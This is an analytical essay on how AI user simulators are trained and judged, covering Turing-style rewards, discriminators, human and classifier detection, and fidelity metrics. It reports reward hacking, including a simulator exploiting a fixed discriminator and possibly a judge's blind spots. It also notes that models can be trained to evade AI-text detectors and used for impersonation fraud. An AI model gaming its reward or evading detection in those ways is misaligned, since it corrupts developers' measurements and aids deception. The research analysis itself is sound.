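reward = −ln(1 − D)

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert produced the behaviour. The reward is about 0.1 when D is 0.1, 0.7 when D is 0.5, and 2.3 when D is 0.9.

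An imitator that exaggerates one of the expert's habits may do well at first. But the discriminator learns from correct labels, so it soon treats the exaggeration as a sign of the imitator and stops rewarding it. Training can settle only when the discriminator can do no better than answer 50% every time. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that the imitator then behaves exactly like the expert, provided the discriminator is arbitrarily powerful. Real discriminators have limited capacity and few recordings, so their failure to tell the two apart is weaker evidence that the imitator behaves like the expert.

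Devlin and colleagues advised against using their navigation classifiers as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a classifier that has stopped learning. They also suggested that a classifier might detect finer differences if it could question the agent, as Turing's judge could.

An experiment with simulated chatbot users shows how quickly a fixed judge can fail. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained to bring a given request to a chatbot. It was rewarded for conveying the whole request, ending the conversation at the right point, and seeming natural to a discriminator that saw the request and the simulated user's messages, but not the chatbot's replies. When the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator maximised the naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing fewer,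 longer messages. For the final version, the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps.

The table compares the ways of rewarding naturalness. A conversation passes if at least one of three detectors rates it at least 50% likely to be real. The last column shows results from the strictest detector, a new discriminator trained to recognise that particular simulator.

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that pass | Average probability of being real, new discriminator |
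|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68% | 25% |
| None | 42% | 7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11% | 1% |
| Language model rating from 1 to 5 | 14% | 1% |
| Language model choosing between real and simulated | 25% | 1% |
| Retrained discriminator | 72% | 9% |
| Real users | 100% | 96% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards gave worse results than using none. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of improving at what the score is meant to measure.

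The retrained discriminator was clearly the best of the four, but it did not solve the problem. Gul and colleagues say their training made the simulator better at the task without making it less natural. The pass rate supports this, but a pass requires fooling only one detector in three. The new discriminator recognised the simulator more easily after reinforcement learning than before. No people judged the conversations, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed the difference.

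### How Turing-RL works

Turing-RL, from June 2026, uses a fixed judge and tries to limit the damage. It is the method behind *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, in which Wang and colleagues train a model to write a particular person's next message, either in a chat with an AI assistant or in a Reddit discussion. They start with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and fine-tune it on real messages. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as follows:

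1. The model receives some of the user's earlier conversations, a short description of the user's habits written by another model, and the current conversation. It writes four candidate replies.
2. For each candidate, a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, acts as the judge. It receives the user's history, the current conversation, the real reply and the candidate, with the two replies in random order. It marks both on whether they address the right point, pursue a goal this user might have and match the user's style. It deducts marks for faults such as copying old messages, confusing the speakers or sounding like a chatbot.
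3. The difference in marks becomes a score from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the judge is sure that the user wrote the real reply, 4 means it can't tell, and 7 means it is sure that the user wrote the candidate.
4. The score becomes a reward, using the formula below.
5. Training makes the candidates with above-average rewards more likely. A separate penalty discourages replies that are much longer or shorter than the real one.

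reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

In one example from the training data, a user asked where rain comes from, and the assistant explained and offered to describe the water cycle. The user's next message was "is it safe to drink the rain". The model's candidate for that message was "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the real message 2.8 marks out of 3 and the candidate 2.0, which made the score 3 and the reward 0.33.

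The judge marked the candidate down mainly on the false claim that the user "consistently types in lowercase" and often leaves out question marks. Of the seven earlier messages the judge had seen from this user, five began with a capital letter and six ended with a question mark. With equal marks for style, the score would have been 4. One example can't show how common such errors are, but if they were common, the simulator would learn a stereotype of how people type instead of this person's habits.

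### Why the score stops counting at 5

Wang and colleagues treat scores of 6 and 7 as 5. Without this cap, the model would get the highest reward when the judge was certain that the model's reply was the human one and the human's reply was the imitation. They consider replies that seem much more human than real ones undesirable and a possible sign of reward hacking, which they saw in early experiments.

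The cap removes the incentive to go past a score of 7, which earns the maximum reward of 0.67. But a candidate the judge can't tell from the real reply earns only 0.5, so the model still gains by seeming slightly more human than the person it imitates.

A perfect copy of the user would not receive the maximum reward. If the judge compared two real replies by the same person, one would usually happen to fit the conversation better, so the copy might score 2 half the time and 6 the other half. Its average reward would be (0.17 + 0.67) ÷ 2, or 0.42, while a system that always scored 5 would receive 0.67. A retrained discriminator would eventually learn to recognise such a system, but a fixed judge can keep rewarding it.

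### What human readers made of Turing-RL

Wang and colleagues had their 360 Prolific participants judge three versions of the model. Participants saw a user's history and two replies, and picked the reply they thought the user had written. This is harder than deciding which reply came from a person, because a reply can sound human without sounding like that user. The table gives the model's win rates.

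| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% (±6.1) | 41% (±4.5) |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% (±5.5) | 52% (±4.9) |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing reward | 57% (±5.0) | 50% (±5.1) |

On chat, the Turing reward beat fine-tuning alone (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it clearly beat fine-tuning alone (p = 0.0095) but not the similarity reward (p = 0.61). The simplest correction for making four comparisons lowers the usual 5% threshold to 1.25%, and only the Reddit result against fine-tuning alone meets it.

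If the aim is to match real users, the chat results give no reason to prefer the Turing reward. The other two versions already had win rates of about 50%, and the Turing reward moved the rate away from that. On Reddit, it brought the win rate up to 50%, but so did the similarity reward. Reddit was also harder to judge, because judges had to read about 1,700 words for each decision. Wang and colleagues treat the human study as a check on broad trends.

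Wang and colleagues also ask whether people are the less reliable judges. For 50 users in each setting, they compared the majority vote of about six readers with the verdict of another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet identified the real reply at least as often as the readers in most cases, and about as often for Turing-RL's chat replies. They take this as support for using Sonnet in place of people. The result supports using Sonnet to detect simulators, but not to predict human verdicts.

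The paper adds that both kinds of judge found Turing-RL the hardest version to distinguish from real users. This is misleading for the human readers of the chats. Turing-RL's 57% win rate with them suggests that they noticed a difference but misread it. Versions with win rates near 50% were harder for them to distinguish.

The Turing reward did not make the content less realistic, at least as Sonnet measured it. Turing-RL's replies overlapped with the real ones about as much as those of the version trained for similarity. But the overlap was small, averaging about 5% on chat and 3% on Reddit in one version of Turing-RL, so there was little similarity to lose. A further test on practical conversations, such as booking a ride, gives better evidence that training for humanness need not damage content. The overlap there was 32% for Turing-RL, 31% for the similarity reward and 18% for fine-tuning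 alone.

### TRACER: passing without a humanness reward

A simulator can also become harder to detect when its reward contains no verdict on humanness. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, simulated customers who talk to a merchant's automated service agent. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each message from real customers with an intent level from 0, when the customer leaves, to 5, when the customer gives contact details. After fine-tuning on real conversations, the simulator talks to the agent and earns a reward for following the same course as a particular real customer:

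reward = 0.2 × correct format + 0.5 × same final intent + 0.3 × similarity of path

similarity of path = e^(−(D + difference in number of turns) ÷ T)

T is the number of turns the real customer took. D is the total gap between the two sequences of intent levels, after they are aligned to allow one customer to move faster than the other. The similarity falls by a further 80% if the simulated customer's intent hardly changes.

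Suppose the real customer's levels were 2, 3, 3 and 5. A simulated customer with levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a D of 1 and a path similarity of 0.78. With the correct format, it scores 0.93. Another simulated customer with levels 2, 3, 3 and 1 has a D of 4, misses the final intent and scores 0.31, though it might sound as human as the first.

For the Turing-style test, Chen and colleagues sampled 500 sessions. Judges saw a real and a simulated conversation with the same customer profile and said which customer was human. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose language model played the customer, 61.8% when the simulator had only been fine-tuned, and 49.5% when it was the full version of TRACER.

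The middle figure makes the last one more convincing because these judges could detect even a simulator trained on real conversations. After reinforcement learning, they no longer could. The reward concerned customers' intentions, but the training apparently changed their manner as well. Judges flagged 17% of TRACER's conversations as too neatly structured, compared with 30% after fine-tuning alone, and 1% as out of character, compared with 10%.

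The judges were ten trained annotators who had labelled data for AI for about a year. Their guide listed typos, filler words and incomplete answers as signs of a person, and perfect grammar and thorough answers as signs of an AI. It also warned that an AI might add typos on purpose. This preparation probably made the judges more alert than ordinary volunteers, but it also focused them on signs such as typos and short answers, which a model trained on real customers' messages learns easily. Judges flagged a lack of human imperfection in 94% to 99% of conversations by three models without such training, but in only 3% of TRACER's. A persona prompt asking for brief, careless messages might have closed much of that gap.

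With one verdict per session, the 49.5% would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the ten judges split the sessions equally, each would have given 50 verdicts. A correlation of only 0.02 between verdicts by the same judge would then widen the margin to about six points. The result is compatible with judges being unable to detect a difference, but also with their being right 55% of the time.

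### What a win rate above 50% means

A win rate above 50%, such as Turing-RL's 57% or GPT-4.5's 73% in the San Diego study, means the system was judged human more often than the real people it was compared with. That may be welcome for a game character meant to convince players. But a simulator that stands in for real users should match them, so 57% is as large an error as 43%.

Suppose 40% of real messages contain a typo, and judges always pick the message with a typo as the human one, guessing if both or neither has one. A simulator that also makes typos in 40% of its messages wins 50% of the time. If it instead makes one in every message, it wins all of the 60% of pairs in which the real message has no typo, and half of the other 40%. Making the simulator less like real users has therefore raised its win rate to 80%.

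A discriminator trained on those messages would learn the opposite rule, that a message without a typo is human. It would identify the real message in 80% of pairs, using the same feature that fooled the human judges.

Turing-RL's chat replies show signs of a similar excess. Sonnet rated them as more closely tied to the conversation and the user than the real replies. In one example, the real user changes the subject, while every model's reply stays with the previous message. Readers may well prefer a reply that follows on neatly, but a company that tested its assistant on simulated users like these would learn too little about how it handles abrupt changes of subject.

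A win rate of 50% can hide similar faults. If a simulator makes too many typos when imitating some users and too few when imitating others, it may win 70% of the time with the first group and 30% with the second. The average would be 50%, even though it imitates neither group well.

### Testing with a different judge

A system tuned to one judge needs testing by another that looks for different things. Wang and colleagues used Qwen as the judge in training and Sonnet in evaluation, but both marked replies on the same three criteria. A simulator that had learned to satisfy those criteria could do well with either. The Prolific readers had no such rubric and still gave Turing-RL higher win rates than the fine-tuned model, which shows that Turing-RL had learned something that also influences people. Wang and colleagues still warn that a simulator may exploit its judge's blind spots, and say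 that their human study only partly answers this concern.

Gul and colleagues found that training with a language model as judge harmed naturalness, and they cite Turing-RL as an example of such training. Their results don't show that Turing-RL failed, because their judges had different instructions from Turing-RL's and they measured success with detectors instead of human readers. A simulator can convince readers and still leave patterns that a classifier recognises easily. Training a new discriminator on Turing-RL's replies would show whether they contain such patterns.

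The final judge should also not be used to choose between versions. If a developer trains twenty simulators with one judge and keeps the one that scores best with a second, the winner may have scored well partly because of the second judge's quirks. A third judge, or a new group of people, would give a fairer estimate.

Wang and colleagues warn that fraudsters could use simulators of particular people to impersonate them, and recommend watermarks and better detectors of AI-written text. But anyone who can run a detector repeatedly can also train a model against it, by rewarding text that the detector classes as human. Even without such direct training, the share of UserLM-2.0's text that the commercial detector Pangram classed as human rose from 51% before reinforcement learning to 59% afterwards.

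## Whether seeming human means behaving as humans do

Training can make a simulated user convincing without making it typical. Suppose a company's help-desk assistant gives a bad answer in 20 of every 100 conversations. After a bad answer, half of the real users give up and half rephrase the question, but a simulated user always rephrases. The simulation would show nobody giving up, when in fact ten real users would in every 100 conversations.

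As with the program that phoned the bakery, a single conversation would not show that the simulator isn't human, because some real people also persist after a bad answer. If the simulator also writes like a person, it can have a win rate of 50% even though none of its users quit at that point, when half of them should.

### Why judges miss an absent behaviour

A judge who knew that the simulator never quits after a bad answer would do better. If shown one conversation from each source, both with a bad answer, this judge could pick any user who quit as the human and would have to guess only when both persisted. The judge would be right 75% of the time. With ten such conversations from each source, the judge would hardly ever be wrong, because ten real users in a row would all persist only about once in a thousand times.

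In most Turing-style tests, each judge sees one conversation from a system they know nothing about. Recruiting more judges doesn't help, because each one still sees what look like two ordinary users.

In Turing's game, a machine has to imitate one individual, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman did. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) instead proposes "Turing Experiments", in which a model has to reproduce the results of a study that researchers have run on many people.

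Conversely, a simulator that quit after half of the bad answers but wrote flawless, formal English would fail the test, even though the company could rely on its count of lost users.

### How the test became evidence of fidelity

Researchers began to use Turing-style tests to validate simulated people soon after language models could write convincingly. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in place of survey respondents. They introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reflects the links between ideas, attitudes and social background within different groups of people. A model needs to meet at least four criteria:

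- **Social Science Turing Test.** People can't distinguish its answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity.** Readers can infer the supposed respondent's background from the answers.
- **Forward continuity.** The answers follow naturally from the background that the model received.
- **Pattern correspondence.** The answers show the same relationships between ideas, backgrounds and behaviour as human data.

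In the first of three studies, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real survey respondents that included details such as ideology, party, race and income. GPT-3 then listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as each respondent had done. The researchers hired 2,873 people to read the 7,675 lists. These judges said that humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, which gives a d' of about 0.01.

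The judges also guessed whether each writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. They were right about 60.1% of the human lists but only 52.8% of GPT-3's. Argyle and colleagues count this as a success because both figures are well above the 33% expected by chance. But the judges' advantage over chance was about a quarter smaller for GPT-3's lists, and their answers about which writers were human did not reveal this difference, since a list can seem ordinary and still fit its supposed writer less well than a real person's list would.

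Another of the studies compared votes, where style plays no part. GPT-3 was given backgrounds from a national election survey and completed a sentence about whom each person had voted for. Its choices matched those of the real respondents 85% to 89% of the time across three elections. The backgrounds included party and ideology, which makes this result less impressive. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans, whose party nearly settles their vote. It was lowest among independents, whose votes a researcher would most need help to predict, at between 53% and 62% on a choice between two candidates.

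In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots on their choices rather than their words. They had versions of ChatGPT answer a personality questionnaire and play economic games involving trust, fairness, risk and cooperation. Scimex's *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?* reports that they compared the results with the choices of 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, GPT-3 was detectably non-human, while GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from people.

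Instead of using human judges, the researchers drew one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the people, and checked which was more common among people. This removes the effect of judges' mistaken ideas about human behaviour, but it still compares one choice with another. Suppose that, when asked to share some money with a stranger, 40% of people give half, 30% give a quarter and 30% give nothing. A chatbot that always gives half makes the more common choice in 60% of comparisons and ties in the rest, so it never loses, even though it reproduces only one of the three choices people make.

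According to an interview that Wadley published for the University of Michigan, the chatbots' personalities and preferences cover a much narrower range than those of humans, which limits their use in product design, policymaking and education. GPT-4 therefore seems able to pass as a random individual, even though it would be a poor substitute for a random sample of people.

Researchers still use Turing-style tests to validate simulated users. *SWE-Together* (2026) introduces a simulated programmer that instructs AI coding agents. Four people compared 156 pairs of real and simulated sessions, and in 46% of 312 verdicts they picked the simulated user as the real one. The 95% interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes 50%, and the paper concludes that the sessions are generally indistinguishable. But the interval is also consistent with judges being right 59% of the time. Even a score of exactly 50%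 would not show that simulated programmers interrupt, correct or abandon an agent as often as real ones do.

Chen and colleagues also used their judges' verdicts to assess TRACER's fidelity, though they had other grounds for confidence in it because TRACER was rewarded for following real customers' intentions.

A benchmark called RealUserSim builds a Turing-style test into its fidelity score. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), the benchmark's creators used a language model to extract profiles from real conversations with chatbots, including habits and sample messages, and put these profiles into the simulator's prompt. Liang Chen's *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that the test is paired and covers five aspects of how users communicate. These are personality and emotion, style, competence, the flow of information and pacing, so the test does not cover what the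 user finally decides.

*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a RealUserSim score of 94.0 for a small model trained as a simulator, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. On a broader set of simulation tasks, the two models scored 65.7 and 64.9, respectively. A developer who saw only the RealUserSim scores would conclude that the small model was far ahead.

### Differences in language

Texts that judges find equally human may still differ measurably. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judge with a classifier built on BERT, an older language model. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, with each reply imitating a particular user. The models came from the Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight were small, with four to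 eight billion parameters, and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier detected every one of them with at least 85% accuracy. Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the models write more like the people they were imitating. Giving them ten of the user's own replies reduced the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts reduced it by another 2 to 10. Describing the user's personality made little difference. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier.

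As a last step, each model wrote 20 candidate replies, and a second classifier chose the one that looked most human. Even then, the BERT classifier usually distinguished the models' text from people's with 70% to 80% accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the small ones.

The features that distinguished the models from people changed during calibration. At first they included the number of hashtags and emojis on X, the length of replies, and toxicity, a measure of insulting or hostile language. Calibration largely corrected the hashtags and emojis, and average word length then became the most useful sign. Toxicity remained important and became more so on X and Reddit. The models also differed from people in how often they expressed positive or negative emotion. Someone who used them to simulate a political argument would therefore get the wrong amount of hostility, which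 may be what the simulation was meant to study.

Bouleimen and colleagues, whose team included Pagan, had found that people could identify AI-written Reddit threads only 61% of the time. Pagan and colleagues suggest that readers check whether a text is plausible but overlook patterns of emotion and structure. The classifier also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled replies.

They also report a trade-off between sounding human and matching the meaning of what the real user wrote. The prompts that best avoided detection produced replies less similar in meaning to the real ones. Median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, and it also fell on the other two sites. When the researchers chose among 20 candidate replies, the one closest in meaning to the real reply was also the hardest to detect only 5% to 10% of the time.

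That last result is weaker evidence of a conflict than Pagan and colleagues suggest. Two unrelated criteria would pick the same reply out of 20 in 5% of cases, and conflicting criteria would do so less often. The result fits two largely unrelated qualities, in which case a developer would have to work on both but need not sacrifice one for the other. Turing-RL's reward for seeming human, for example, had not made its content less realistic. Similarity to a single real reply is also a strict standard, because the same person might have answered differently an hour later.

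Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, had more success fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 5,000 German and 5,000 English replies from X. Fine-tuning raised the similarity of its German replies to human ones from 0.80 to 0.97 on one measure of the range of topics and meanings, and made its text harder to detect as machine-written. This result conflicts less with that of Pagan and colleagues than it seems to, because Münker's model had already been trained to follow instructions, and Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly helped models of that kind.

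### Easy to recognise, yet closer to people's reactions

A classifier that recognises a simulator by its word length has found a real difference, but that difference may not affect what the simulated users do. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) measured detectability and behaviour separately in *ConvApparel*. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with an AI assistant and collected 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the shopping tasks used a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue poorly.

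They then built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which allowed it to leave if annoyed. The second also received the three most similar real conversations at every turn. The third was fine-tuned on the real conversations.

A classifier trained to separate real shoppers from simulated ones recognised all three simulators, giving their conversations an average 0.4% probability of being human. It was about 99% accurate on new conversations. Much of the difference was in vocabulary, since a simple classifier using only words and pairs of words was 92% accurate.

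The two simulators that used real data came much closer to people than the prompted one did in the length of conversations, the kinds of request and the acceptance of recommendations. Statistical tests still found differences between these two simulators and people on most measures, but found none between two separate groups of real shoppers. *ConvApparel* therefore only partly supports the reverse case. The classifier's scores were close to zero for all three simulators, although two of them behaved considerably more like people than the third.

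Meshi and colleagues also gave the second and third simulators data only from shoppers who had used the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Both expressed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had done. The prompted simulator adapted less realistically. Adapting to an unfamiliar assistant matters to developers because a simulator's training data never covers a new version of an assistant. However, the experiment tried only one kind of bad assistant, and did not include, for example, a long-winded or repetitive one.

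A simulator's apparent skill can also depend on how the assistant talks. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant said only whether each attempt had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. With the details repeated, the simulator apparently didn't have to remember what it had tried. A developer who shortened the assistant's replies might see completions fall and mistake a weakness in the simulator for one in the assistant.

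*ConvApparel* also suggests that transcripts are a poor guide to how users feel. After each task, the shoppers rated their own satisfaction turn by turn. Other people estimated it from the transcripts, and their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.16 with the shoppers' own. A language model did no better, but its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human readers'. The readers and the model largely agreed about how satisfied the shoppers were, and they were mostly wrong. A simulator could therefore convince both and still react to the assistant in ways that real shoppers wouldn't.

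### Customers who make the job easy

The clearest way to see whether simulated users behave like people is to give people the same tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this with tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, in which a language model normally plays the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

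The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the customers were people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and the agent's success rate with them reached 77.8%. This 14-point difference is much larger than most improvements a developer would hope to detect.

The simulators' messages suggest why. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators tended to give names, addresses and order numbers at the start, whereas people waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators politely tried another approach. Any one simulated customer might pass for a person, but an agent's job is easier when none of its customers are vague or angry.

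Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each feature, such as politeness, they compared the model's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness, calculated as 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3). The index averages six parts: communication style, sharing of information, clarification, reaction to errors, the agent's success rate on tasks of different difficulty, and ratings of the agent afterwards. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

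A success rate close to the human one can also be misleading. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble in following the task, not to realistic difficulty. A developer who mixed these simulators with overly helpful ones could reach 63.6% by combining two kinds of error. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt based on their findings. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

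The word counts behind the index are crude, and many of the 31 models are now old. A later study used newer ones and looked at whole patterns of behaviour. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators. Their method then has three steps:

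1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers.
2. Software sorts the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
3. A formula compares the share of real conversations in each group, P, with the share of simulated ones, Q.

The main formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q:

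divergence = ½ Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q ÷ M)

The measure is zero when real and simulated users fall into the groups in the same proportions. In the help-desk example, it would rise because no simulated users fall into the group that gives up. People who read three of the descriptions could pick out the one from a different group 87% of the time, so the groups reflect differences that people can recognise.

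| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

Even the best general-purpose models were many times further from real users than real users were from each other. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who rejected a solution or asked for an alternative, but it produced too few terse users who gave orders and too many who offered greetings and warm thanks. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation slightly reduced the divergence from real users, to 0.226 for coding, because the two models leave out somewhat different behaviours.

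Part of the gap may come from the assistant. The real users had talked to earlier versions of ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to a 2026 Qwen model. Real users might also have been less terse, or given up less often, with a better assistant. Comparing two groups of real users doesn't account for this, since both had used ChatGPT. The ranking of the simulators is more reliable than the size of the gap, because all 24 talked to the same assistant.

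### Customers who don't buy

The volunteers in the tau-bench study were completing a set task, not arranging their own travel. Liang Chen argues that such volunteers can't show how real customers lose interest, because the researchers have already decided what the customers want. Chen's study instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of the conversations.

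Letting a simulator hold whole conversations would have created a problem, since each would soon have taken its own course and a difference in the customer's behaviour could have been a response to something different from the agent. Chen therefore had the simulator continue real conversations. The procedure, known as teacher forcing, works as follows:

1. Stop a real conversation just before one of the customer's messages, about 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through.
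2. Give the simulator everything up to that point, with a profile of the customer, and have it write the next message.
3. Have another language model label the real message and the simulated one as resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding.
4. Compare the labels.

Chen applied this to 374 conversations, about half of which ended in a payment, using Anthropic's Claude to simulate the customers. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages were labelled "resisting", compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share labelled "considering" was 21.9% for real messages and 40.1% for simulated ones. At a point where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated customer asked how much the service cost.

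A question about price would not seem mechanical to a judge. Even a judge who knew exactly how often real and simulated customers were at each stage would correctly tell whether a customer was real less than 60% of the time if they knew only the stage of one message. But a sales manager who relied on the simulator would expect far more interested customers than there are.

The errors were largest after the agent described what it was selling. Real customers then considered the offer in 45% of their messages, while simulated customers did so in 75%. An agent trained on the simulated customers would learn to pitch more often than it should.

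Chen's main statistic should be interpreted more cautiously. Chen scores the five stages from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding, then subtracts the real customer's score from the simulated one's. The average difference was 0.40 for customers who never paid and 0.09 for those who did. Chen treats the gap of 0.30 between these averages as the measure of infidelity and holds that it would be zero for a faithful simulator.

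Even a perfect simulator can differ from real customers when they are grouped by whether they later paid, because it can't know how a conversation will end. Suppose that at some point half of customers refuse and never pay, while the other half ask the price and later pay. A perfect simulator would refuse half the time and ask the price half the time. It would seem too keen compared with the customers who never paid and too reluctant compared with those who did, so the gap would be well above zero.

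Averages over all customers don't have this flaw. When the two groups are weighted by their real sizes, about 22% of customers' messages were resisting, compared with 14% of the simulator's, and about 25% were considering, compared with 42%. The simulated customers were still too keen, but the difference in resistance is somewhat smaller than in the headline figures.

By the same reasoning, a better prompt may have helped more than Chen thinks. When Chen told the simulator that it could be impatient, uninterested or evasive, the average difference fell to 0.10 for customers who never paid and became −0.19 for those who did. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, but the overall difference is only about 0.02 when weighted by the real numbers of customers. Even a faithful simulator would look slightly too keen compared with customers who never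 paid and too reluctant compared with those who did. One could test the prompt by comparing real and simulated replies among customers whose conversations had gone similarly up to that point, whatever they did later.

The method also can't show whether simulated customers walk away, despite the paper's title. It compares messages only where the real customer wrote another one, and the simulator always has to write one too, so the point at which a customer stopped answering is never compared. Chen expects errors to build up over a whole simulated conversation, but did not test this. The study covers one service in one language, where a parent may refuse indirectly out of politeness. Language models assigned all the labels, though simulated customers again came out as too keen when Chen had a model from a different company do the labelling.

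### When passing unnoticed is what matters

The win rate is useful despite these failures because it measures whether a system can take a person's place without anyone noticing, which is what matters for some purposes. Jones and Bergen conclude that current systems can effectively imitate people in short interactions, and the missing range of behaviour does not affect that conclusion.

A fraudster, for example, needs only one believable character, not a bot that reproduces everything people do, and can pick whichever character works best. GPT-4.5's persona of an introverted nineteen-year-old would be just as dangerous if it represented nineteen-year-olds poorly. Measures of fidelity could even understate the risk, because a bot that always plays the same charming stranger would score badly on the range of its behaviour. However, the test should resemble the fraud, and most victims don't know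 that they may be talking to a machine. Judges who have been warned are likely to be more suspicious than those victims.

Game characters are a similar case, since players pay for the impression of a human. But players may meet the same character fifty times, and a guard who hesitates at a doorway seems mechanical by the tenth evening, even if he seemed human at first. Judges who play a single round don't see this repetition, so a developer should let them play several rounds with the same character.

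In principle, testing whether judges can tell humans from machines is also a sound way to measure fidelity. If no judge could tell a simulator's users from real ones, even with thousands of conversations from each and full knowledge of how the simulator worked, then the simulator would behave as people do in those situations. A normal test is limited because judges see so little and rely on a few familiar signs. Showing them a batch of conversations from each source would bring the test closer to the ideal, but each verdict would take more work.

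### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | What has to match | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the risk of deception | The impression one person forms in one encounter | Win rate in live conversation, or pass rate with people who have had no warning |
| Making a game character convincing | The impression players form over many encounters | Win rate after several rounds with the same character |
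| Predicting how many users will quit, buy or succeed | The share of users who do each | Difference between real and simulated shares, with a margin of error |
| Finding the kinds of user an assistant serves badly | The range of behaviour | Divergence from real users, set against the divergence between two groups of real users |
| Testing a changed assistant | How behaviour shifts when the assistant changes | Reactions to assistants that the simulator has not met before |
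| Imitating a particular person | That person's choices | Error on choices that the simulator has not seen |

What people say about themselves is only a partial guide to what they do. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in a version that includes the recent model Claude Opus 5.5, compares five ways of describing a person to the model. The average error in predicting someone's personality scores fell from 0.65 with the least informative description to 0.47 with both survey and interview answers. But the error in predicting choices in economic games stayed between 0.27 and 0.29 whichever description the model received.

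Better descriptions of how a person behaves can help more. In a later study, *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a model describe a user, simulated the conversation from that description, and revised the description wherever the simulated user had behaved differently from the real one. Ten rounds raised the average fidelity score from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10. Another language model gave the fidelity scores by comparing the simulated conversation with the real one, rather than judging which seemed more human. The researchers also trained a small model to write such descriptions without the revisions, and the users simulated from them were more varied and more faithful to individuals.

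Measures of fidelity may disagree, and it is not obvious which a developer should trust. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulator trained on real conversations matched people more closely than prompted simulators did in punctuation, typing errors, message length and when it ended a conversation. According to the paper, nobody can tell in advance which of these measures will predict how good an assistant becomes when it trains with the simulator. For a booking assistant, the point at which users give up probably matters much more than their typing errors.

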